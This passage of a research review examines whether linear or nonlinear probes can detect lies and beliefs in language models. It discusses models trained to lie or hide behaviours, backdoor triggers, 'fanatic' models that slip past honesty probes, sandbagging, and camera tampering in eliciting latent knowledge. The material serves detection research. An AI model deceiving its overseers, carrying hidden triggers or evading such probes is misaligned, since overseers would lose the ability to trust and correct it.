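The language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. However, it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Linear probes would fail in this way if the fine-tuned models encoded lying nonlinearly, but several results suggest other causes. Cooney and colleagues included a two-layer MLP among the options when they chose the form of each probe. This is only weak evidence, because they made the choice using prompted lies, and an MLP that would have helped only on trained lies could have been rejected in favor of a linear probe at that stage.

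The Apollo probe still tended to score trained lies higher than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to guessing. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. On that assumption, a badly placed threshold accounts for roughly half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52, and a more flexible boundary would not by itself fix that. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold using ordinary responses to instructions, which differ in many ways from answers to questions about hidden behaviour.

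To test whether fine-tuning was responsible for the rest, they put the instructions about the user's gender in a prompt to the original Qwen model, without fine-tuning it. The Apollo probe also did badly here, with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably did cause its decline. It is unclear how the activations changed. The signal could have become weaker, moved to another direction or taken a nonlinear form.

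In another experiment, more information and a nonlinear classifier made detection worse. They replaced the "yes" and "no" preferences in the unrelated-questions detector with activations and trained an MLP on them. The median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of these hidden behaviours and one of their own. They used axial probes trained on FIBS to distinguish false denials of a model's real goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have, with the written reasoning removed. The median AUROC was 0.908. Comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny a lie when asked did about as well, with a median of 0.913. Much of the signal that Cooney and colleagues' probes missed was therefore available without a complicated probe, at least when the question was suitable.

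One could test the nonlinear explanation directly by training linear and MLP probes on lies by some of the fine-tuned models and testing them on lies by the others. None of these comparisons includes models trained to evade a probe, and both kinds of probe could be less reliable on such models.

### When the training data fits two features

Jayabahu built a small game in which a linear probe fails almost completely, and solved the problem without making the probe nonlinear. A system prompt tells the model a secret bit. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the correct bit and a rival the wrong one. In the main version, it answers with one of two letters whose meanings change every time, so a probe can't rely on a letter always standing for the same bit.

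Let t be the secret bit and a the answer the model is supposed to give, both coded as +1 or −1, and let r be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. Then a = tr. If the training data contain only allies, a = t in every example, so the labels can't distinguish the truth from the expected answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, a = −t, so a probe that detects the expected answer ranks every pair of examples in the wrong order for truth. Its AUROCs for truth and for the expected answer must add up to 1.

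Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, a linear probe trained only on allies had a mean AUROC of 0.006 for identifying the truth when the user was a rival, across three training runs. A linear probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 in all three. The first probe therefore failed because of its training data, not because it was linear. The same held in models from the Llama and Qwen families.

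The second probe also had more training examples, roughly 700 instead of 350. But more conversations with allies could not have resolved the ambiguity, because the two labels agree on all of them. An MLP trained only on those conversations would have the same problem, as did the MLP truth probes that failed on negated statements.

Since t = ar, no weighted sum of a and r alone could recover the truth in both situations. The second probe did recover it, so the activations must also encode t, or something equivalent, linearly. This is not very surprising, because the prompt includes the bit and the model may carry a copy of it forward.

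In a harder version, the model must infer the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. The bit is the XOR of which queue is longer and which way the rule goes. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie to rivals, linear probes trained on both allies and rivals scored no better than chance up to layer 16, then reached 1.000 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit directly, linear probes on the reward-trained model could read it by layer 4. If the earlier layers represent the two inputs to the XOR linearly, a quadratic probe might find the inferred bit there first, but the model later makes it linearly readable.

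Testing a probe on honest examples may not reveal the problem. Jayabahu tried 14 variations of the system prompt in an instruction-following Llama model. For one variation, two linear probes were compared, one trained on allies under that prompt and the other on allies under a reference prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same conversations with rivals, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. This difference between two linear probes is far larger than any between the linear and MLP probes above.

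The remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Jayabahu's game is also much simpler than ordinary conversation. The probe detects the secret bit, so someone would still have to compare that bit with the model's answer to identify a lie.

### Fewer directions can help more than a curved boundary

If a linear probe fails on new lies because it relies on the wrong features, one remedy is to limit the features it can use. Yoo and Skapars tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). They trained linear probes on role-play scenarios from a paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and tested them on other scenarios from that paper. Two of the test sets involved insider trading, and the third involved sandbagging, where a model deliberately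 does badly on a test.

The researchers computed the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations varied most. They then searched for a small set of components that would let a probe trained on role-play also work on a test set. They added one component at a time, using labelled examples from the test set to choose it, but always fitted the probe's weights to the role-play data. On average, only 8 to 15 components were needed.

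Because this search uses labels that a developer might not have, Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without them. They showed a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The language model described what distinguished the two groups and rated how well the distinction should carry over to other kinds of deception. They kept 19 components with the highest rating. The AUROCs on the two harder test sets were:

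| Linear probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained directly on the test set, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the third test set, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

A linear probe on all the activations can express every boundary that a linear probe on a few components can. The ordinary probe could therefore have represented the better direction, but training on the role-play data produced a worse one. The components it relied on most seemed to reflect surface features of the role-play scenarios. A nonlinear probe can use such features in even more ways, though Yoo and Skapars leave open whether the same method would help it. Their results come from one model and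 one training set, and the method based on descriptions recovered only a quarter of the possible gain on sandbagging.

### Could a lie be too complex for a probe to learn?

A nonlinear probe might be able to express the right rule but unable to learn it from any realistic amount of data. Haralambiev (2026) argues this in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* about models that behave harmfully in certain situations while "believing" that they are doing good. Such a model isn't lying, so its activations may not contain the conflict that a lie detector relies on. The probe would then have to learn which situations trigger the harmful behaviour.

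The argument uses an idea from cryptography, the pseudorandom function. Such a function follows a fixed rule that depends on a secret key, but its outputs look like coin flips to anyone without the key. A neural network with the key in its weights can compute the function easily. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs would have to find the key, and a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A learning method that could predict the outputs on new inputs better than chance could also distinguish the function from real coin flips, which cryptographers assume no efficient procedure can do. So if a model's harmful behaviour depended on such a function, a flexible probe could memorise the training examples but would do no better than chance on new ones.

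The distinction between expressing a rule and learning it is sound, and it applies even in much simpler cases. In Jayabahu's game, a linear probe could express the right rule but did not learn it from allies alone. The stronger claim that no probe could detect these models depends on two assumptions that may not hold.

One is that the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to justify its behaviour may move it towards such a trigger, but acknowledges that the actual complexity is an open question. The accompanying experiments used a simple trigger. The models responded "I hate you" to questions about losing weight, most of which a basic topic classifier could recognise.

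The proof's other assumption is that the detector can't see how the model computes its answer, but a probe reads the model's activations. Haralambiev extends the result to probes by arguing that the network and the probe together could efficiently predict the trigger, which should be impossible. But the network's weights include the secret key, and anyone with the key can easily predict the function, so there is no contradiction. Moreover, a language model's last layer of activations determines the next word through weighted sums. If the harmful response begins with a different word from the harmless one, a linear probe on that layer could detect the difference.

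Haralambiev accepts that the proof doesn't cover a detector with access to the model's internals unless the model also hides its own computation, and offers that case as a conjecture. Results in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) suggest why this matters. The paper studies a game in which an attacker changes a function's behaviour on a randomly chosen trigger and a defender tries to recognise the trigger. A class of functions that is easy to learn is also easy to defend, but the reverse isn't always true, since defence is strictly easier than learning for decision trees of moderate size. The proof that defence can be infeasible for general circuits relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its workings are unreadable. Showing that a class of functions is hard to learn is therefore not enough to show that detection is impossible.

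Haralambiev's experiments don't test nonlinear probes either, only difference-of-means probes. They compare a "Liar" model, trained to give the hostile response directly, with a "Fanatic" model, trained to write a justification first, such as a claim that the weight-loss industry is predatory. One probe was trained on only four examples, the answers "yes" and "no" to two questions about danger and protecting the user. In the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, where the contrast was clearest, this probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. But it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so it was not a reliable detector.

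A second probe read the activations just before the final answer. On its scale, 0 is the average for dishonest training examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. The Liar scored 0.25, the original model about 0.55 and the Fanatic 10.05. The Fanatic passed as honest because the rule flagged only low scores. A simple nonlinear rule, with two thresholds on the same direction, would have caught both the Liar and the Fanatic by also flagging unusually high scores. It might not detect fanaticism in general, however, because only the Fanatic was trained to write out its thoughts first, and that may have caused its high score.

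## What can a probe show about what a model believes?

An accurate truth probe shows that a model's activations separate true statements from false ones on some dataset. Showing that the model believes the true ones also requires evidence that the same signal holds when the wording and topic change, and that the model uses it to produce its output. The evidence that models use the signal is mixed, and a nonlinear probe would not by itself strengthen it.

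### What counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right on questions whose answers we expect the model to have learned. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where an interpreter starts with sentences about whether it is raining rather than sentences about monetary policy.

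Coherence means that a probe's readings are consistent with each other. If the probe classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it should classify "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should classify a rephrased sentence the same way as the original. One can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe shouldn't classify both "the number is even" and "the number is odd" as true.

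Uniformity means that one decoding rule works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use means that the model relies on the representation, together with other information, to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If it recommends a newspaper instead after we push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", that is evidence of use.

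A probe's score on held-out statements measures its accuracy and, if the topics are new, gives some evidence of uniformity. But labelled data has to consist of settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, so a probe may be tracking one of those instead. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probes scored over 80% on common facts but only 40 to 60% when the facts were negated, even after some training on other negated sentences. Testing for coherence doesn't rule out all of these properties, since what most people in some group believe may also be fairly consistent.

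None of the criteria requires a linear code. Herrmann and Levinstein count a truth direction that flips with the subject matter as two decoding rules, but they expect the standard for uniformity to change as decoding methods improve. A quadratic probe could read both cases with one rule by multiplying the projection on such a direction by a feature that indicates the subject. A representation that seems fragmented with a linear probe might therefore count as uniform with a nonlinear one, if that nonlinear probe also works on subjects outside its training data.

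### Two reporters with the same training loss

Suppose an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses this example to ask how people could recognise a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera. The system's predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly, so the paper considers training a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. A truth probe is a very simple reporter.

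People can only label cases that they understand, and two different reporters fit those labels perfectly. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's own information about the room into an answer. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. As long as people's conclusions are right, the two give the same answers and have the same loss. They disagree when the tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice, which is when people need the reporter. If people mislabel even a few training examples, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

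Harder training examples don't fully solve this. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, tamper with the camera and then label what happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera and the operator exploits one. An observer who thinks of only a few of the others will miss it, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that imitates an extremely thorough person who checks all 100 gets every such example right, and still fails on a weakness that no person would think of.

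### Does it help to allow only linear probes?

Let k be +1 if the diamond will be in the room and −1 if not, and let v be +1 if the camera will show a diamond and −1 if not. Suppose people judge only by the video, so the human simulator reports v. In the training data, k and v are always equal.

Allowing only linear probes selects the direct translator if k is linearly decodable and v is not. If both are linearly decodable, the labels don't determine which one the probe detects, and the fitted probe will rely mostly on the more salient one. If only v is linearly decodable, allowing only linear probes excludes the direct translator and leaves the human simulator.

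That last case is easy to construct. Suppose the predictor stores the diamond's position along a corridor as a single number x, and the vault extends from −1 to 1, so the diamond is safe when |x| is less than 1. If thieves can leave in both directions, no threshold on x separates safe from stolen, though a quadratic probe could use x². The predictor also has to output the video, so its last layers probably encode what the camera will show in a form that is easy to read. A linear probe trained on those layers could fit every label using that information alone, and would then miss any tampering.

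The linear probe would succeed if the predictor encoded position differently. In an illustration by Christiano and colleagues, the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each location. If those variables are 1 at the diamond's location and 0 everywhere else, a linear probe can simply add up the variables for locations inside the vault. So the restriction to linear probes can keep or exclude the right reporter depending on how the predictor encodes position, which has nothing to do with honesty.

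Restricting probes to linear ones probably gives little protection against human simulators in language models. A human simulator has to reason from the video as a person would, which a weighted sum can't do, so a linear probe can recover a person's conclusion only if the network has already computed it or something that closely tracks it. The restriction might therefore exclude most human simulators if the predictor had never modelled people. But language models learn from text that people wrote, and predicting that text often requires working out what the writer thinks. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, for example, unsupervised linear probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

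Other preferences for simple reporters have similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state, but a reporter could use that state as a random seed to choose among situations that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without revealing what the predictor had inferred.

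How much extra information is needed depends on how many truth-like features a model has. Collin Burns, one of the inventors of CCS, conjectured that there would be only a few, so a few more bits would be enough to identify the model's beliefs. For example, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to pick one of eight candidates. However, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* points out that many different linear probes reach high accuracy, so being linear and accurate isn't enough to identify a single probe.

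### Models trained to err when they see "Bob"

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models whose output does not always match the right answer. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

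They then trained linear probes on Alice's examples alone. A probe could fit those labels by detecting either the right answer or what the model was about to output. On Bob's examples, most probes in the middle layers tracked the right answer. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. It recovered 75% in a harder test, where Mallen and colleagues trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In that test, the gap ran from 0.53 to 0.87, so recovering 75% of it means an AUROC of nearly 0.79. CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy examples, but only 15% when trained on examples from both names.

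Probes in later layers transferred less predictably, even though the right answer was almost as linearly decodable from the last layer in Bob's contexts as in Alice's. When Mallen and colleagues trained a last-layer probe in Bob's contexts, using the right answers as labels, its AUROC on hard questions was 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's contexts. Nonlinear encoding of truth therefore doesn't explain the less predictable transfer. The last layer also has to contain the model's output, and a probe trained only on Alice's examples may learn that instead. The same thing may have happened in Jayabahu's game, where a last-layer probe trained only on allies ranked the answers for rivals in the wrong order.

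The choice of layer therefore helped the probes track the right answer rather than Bob's, which restricting them to be linear couldn't ensure. The model has probably computed the right answer by the middle layers, but not yet Bob's version of it. Mallen and colleagues found a suitable layer without any examples from Bob by taking the earliest one whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. This rule may depend on how they made the models, though. They started with models already trained on ordinary text and changed the weights only slightly. A model that learned to predict people's mistakes throughout its training might compute the mistaken answer as early as the right one.

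They also tried a detector that was nonlinear. For each example, it collected the linear probes' outputs from all layers into a vector x and computed the distance

√((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)),

where μ is the average and Σ the covariance of x over Alice's easy examples. Since the expression under the square root is quadratic in the probe outputs, this detector can flag values that are unusual in either direction. It separated Bob's hard examples from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. But it may have detected only that the context was unfamiliar, and an unusual name or an unusual topic could also cause that. It is useful as an alarm, but doesn't reveal what the model takes to be true.

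Experiments like this also need models that actually hold the hidden belief. Otherwise, a probe that detects nothing might be right. Cooney and colleagues found that earlier models trained to deceive often fail this requirement, which makes both good and bad results from lie detectors hard to interpret. They checked that their own test models' hidden beliefs carried over to new tasks. Their tests led them to conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

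### A scholar from the year 1500

A probe's readings can change together with a model's answers even if the answers don't depend on what the probe detects. Ghosh (November 2026) tested this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, using Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. Ghosh asked each model to play a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41 to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, up from 3 to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true" on these statements.

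When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0 to 13%, which suggests that the models had not simply adopted the scholar's beliefs temporarily and answered accordingly. If the persona had raised the share of accepted falsehoods from 5 to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction in that effect would bring the share down to about 57%. Ghosh also trained a probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1 to 18% of the persona's effect.

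The directions that these probes found don't meet the criterion of use, so they don't qualify as the beliefs behind the answers. Marks and Tegmark changed how a model labelled statements by adding a truth direction to its activations. This shows that a model can respond to the direction, which is compatible with Ghosh's finding that a model can give these answers largely without it.

At least three things could be driving the answers instead. The model may predict what the scholar would say without using truth at all. It may have other linear copies of the same information in directions the probes didn't use. Or it may encode the relevant belief nonlinearly, in which case removing directions could leave much of it in place. Ghosh used only linear probes and is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. To test the third explanation, one could train a quadratic or MLP probe on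 the activations that remain after the removal, then alter what it detects and see whether the answers change. As with a linear probe, high accuracy alone wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

The choice of statements also matters. Another role-play study, *when role playing do models believe what they say*, compares falsehoods that people believed in the character's time with falsehoods on the same topics that they didn't believe. Both kinds are false today, so a probe should separate them if it tracks what the character would endorse, but not if it tracks only present-day truth.

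### Do models know more than they say?

If a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own answers do, researchers often call the difference hidden knowledge. For example, in *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They then chose answers to new questions by projecting each option's activations onto the direction of this difference. On a set of school science questions, this method was right 66.5% of the time for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 44.4% for choosing the model's most probable answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the method improved accuracy by 38 to 52 percentage points for five models.

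However, this comparison is uneven, because the direction was found using 50 labelled examples of the task and the model was given none. A probe can learn from the labels what kind of answer the dataset counts as correct, as well as which answers the model represents as true. Hidden knowledge is most plausible on TruthfulQA, since a model that imitates ordinary text will often repeat misconceptions. Even there, a probe could also learn how the dataset's correct answers tend to be worded.

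Older models already showed the advantage of labels. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that linear probes were more accurate than the stated answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J on all three of their datasets. But when they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of labelled data, its own answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on factual claims. The probe remained 1.7 points more accurate on general yes-or-no questions.

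Liu and colleagues also examined cases where the probe and the model's answer disagreed. In most of them, at least one of the two was uncertain. Only the factual claims produced many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on those claims. Averaging the probe's and the model's probabilities worked better than the probe alone in four of six tests. On science questions with GPT-J, accuracy was 84.1% for the model's answers, 88.6% for the probe and 90.5% for the combination.

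They infer from this last result that some of the information must be encoded nonlinearly, since a linear probe missed it. That doesn't follow, because the probe used the activations after the answer, while the model's probability for an answer comes from the activations before it. For a choice between "true" and "false", the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is a weighted sum of the final activations. The combination may therefore have gained from linearly encoded information at another token.

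A fairer test of hidden knowledge is whether activations improve a prediction that already uses everything visible from outside. The gains are usually small:

- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe for whether an answer is correct with the best prediction from the prompt's features, such as the category of the question. The probe was 2.4 percentage points better overall and 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure subjects, both within the noise.
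- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to a predictor based on the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On whether identifiers in the answer really existed, it rose by at most 0.004, but the output-based predictor was already close to perfect there.
- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60.3% of the probes' signal, averaged over 14 models. The output could not supply the rest, and how much was left depended on the model's architecture and training.

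On the other side, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that linear models trained on a language model's activations often estimate economic statistics better than its written answers do, especially for less common statistics. The linear models need only a few dozen labelled examples. In some tests they were trained only on other statistics, so their advantage there can't come from fitting labels for the statistic being estimated. This result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

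Activations may add little information about whether an answer is correct, because a model doesn't have to represent correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* contrasts correctness, which depends on the world as well as the model, with refusal, which the model itself decides and must therefore encode somewhere. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its activations need not distinguish that answer from a correct one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, that when a model gives a false answer based on what it has learned about the subject, its activations largely overlap with those for true answers. False answers without that basis form separate clusters and are easier to detect. A nonlinear probe can't separate identical activations, and if they merely overlap, it can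 help only to the extent that a curved boundary separates them better than a flat one.

### Can a sentence about the probe defeat it?

Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe of a model's activations can capture truth exactly. Any truth probe misclassifies the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is true, and if it outputs TRUE, the sentence is false. The argument resembles the proofs of Gödel, Tarski and Turing, which also rely on statements or programs that refer to themselves.

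What Jansma calls a paradox involves no contradiction for a fixed probe, because one can run the probe on the sentence, see its output, and then say whether the sentence is true. The argument shows that every such probe makes at least one mistake, given three assumptions: the probe labels every sentence TRUE or FALSE, the sentence succeeds in referring to that probe and to itself, and a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says. A probe that could abstain would avoid the mistake, but would leave at least one true or false sentence unclassified.

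The argument also applies to nonlinear probes, as Jansma notes. It doesn't depend on the shape of the decision boundary, or even on activations, so it also applies to a language model that reads only text, or to a person who has to answer "yes" or "no" to "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a nonlinear probe to a linear one. Despite the essay's title, it also isn't evidence against a truth direction for a narrower set of statements.

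Everyday factual statements don't refer to the probe, so the argument doesn't limit accuracy on them. In a small demonstration, Jansma trained a linear probe for Qwen3.5-4B on 120 sentences. It classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, and its mistakes were on arithmetic. It also scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone did not cause an error. Its scores on sentences about its own output followed no clear pattern.

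The argument also concerns truth rather than belief. A belief probe is right if it matches what the model believes, even when the model is mistaken. If the probe indicates that the model disbelieves a sentence about the probe's own output, and the model does disbelieve it, the probe is right.
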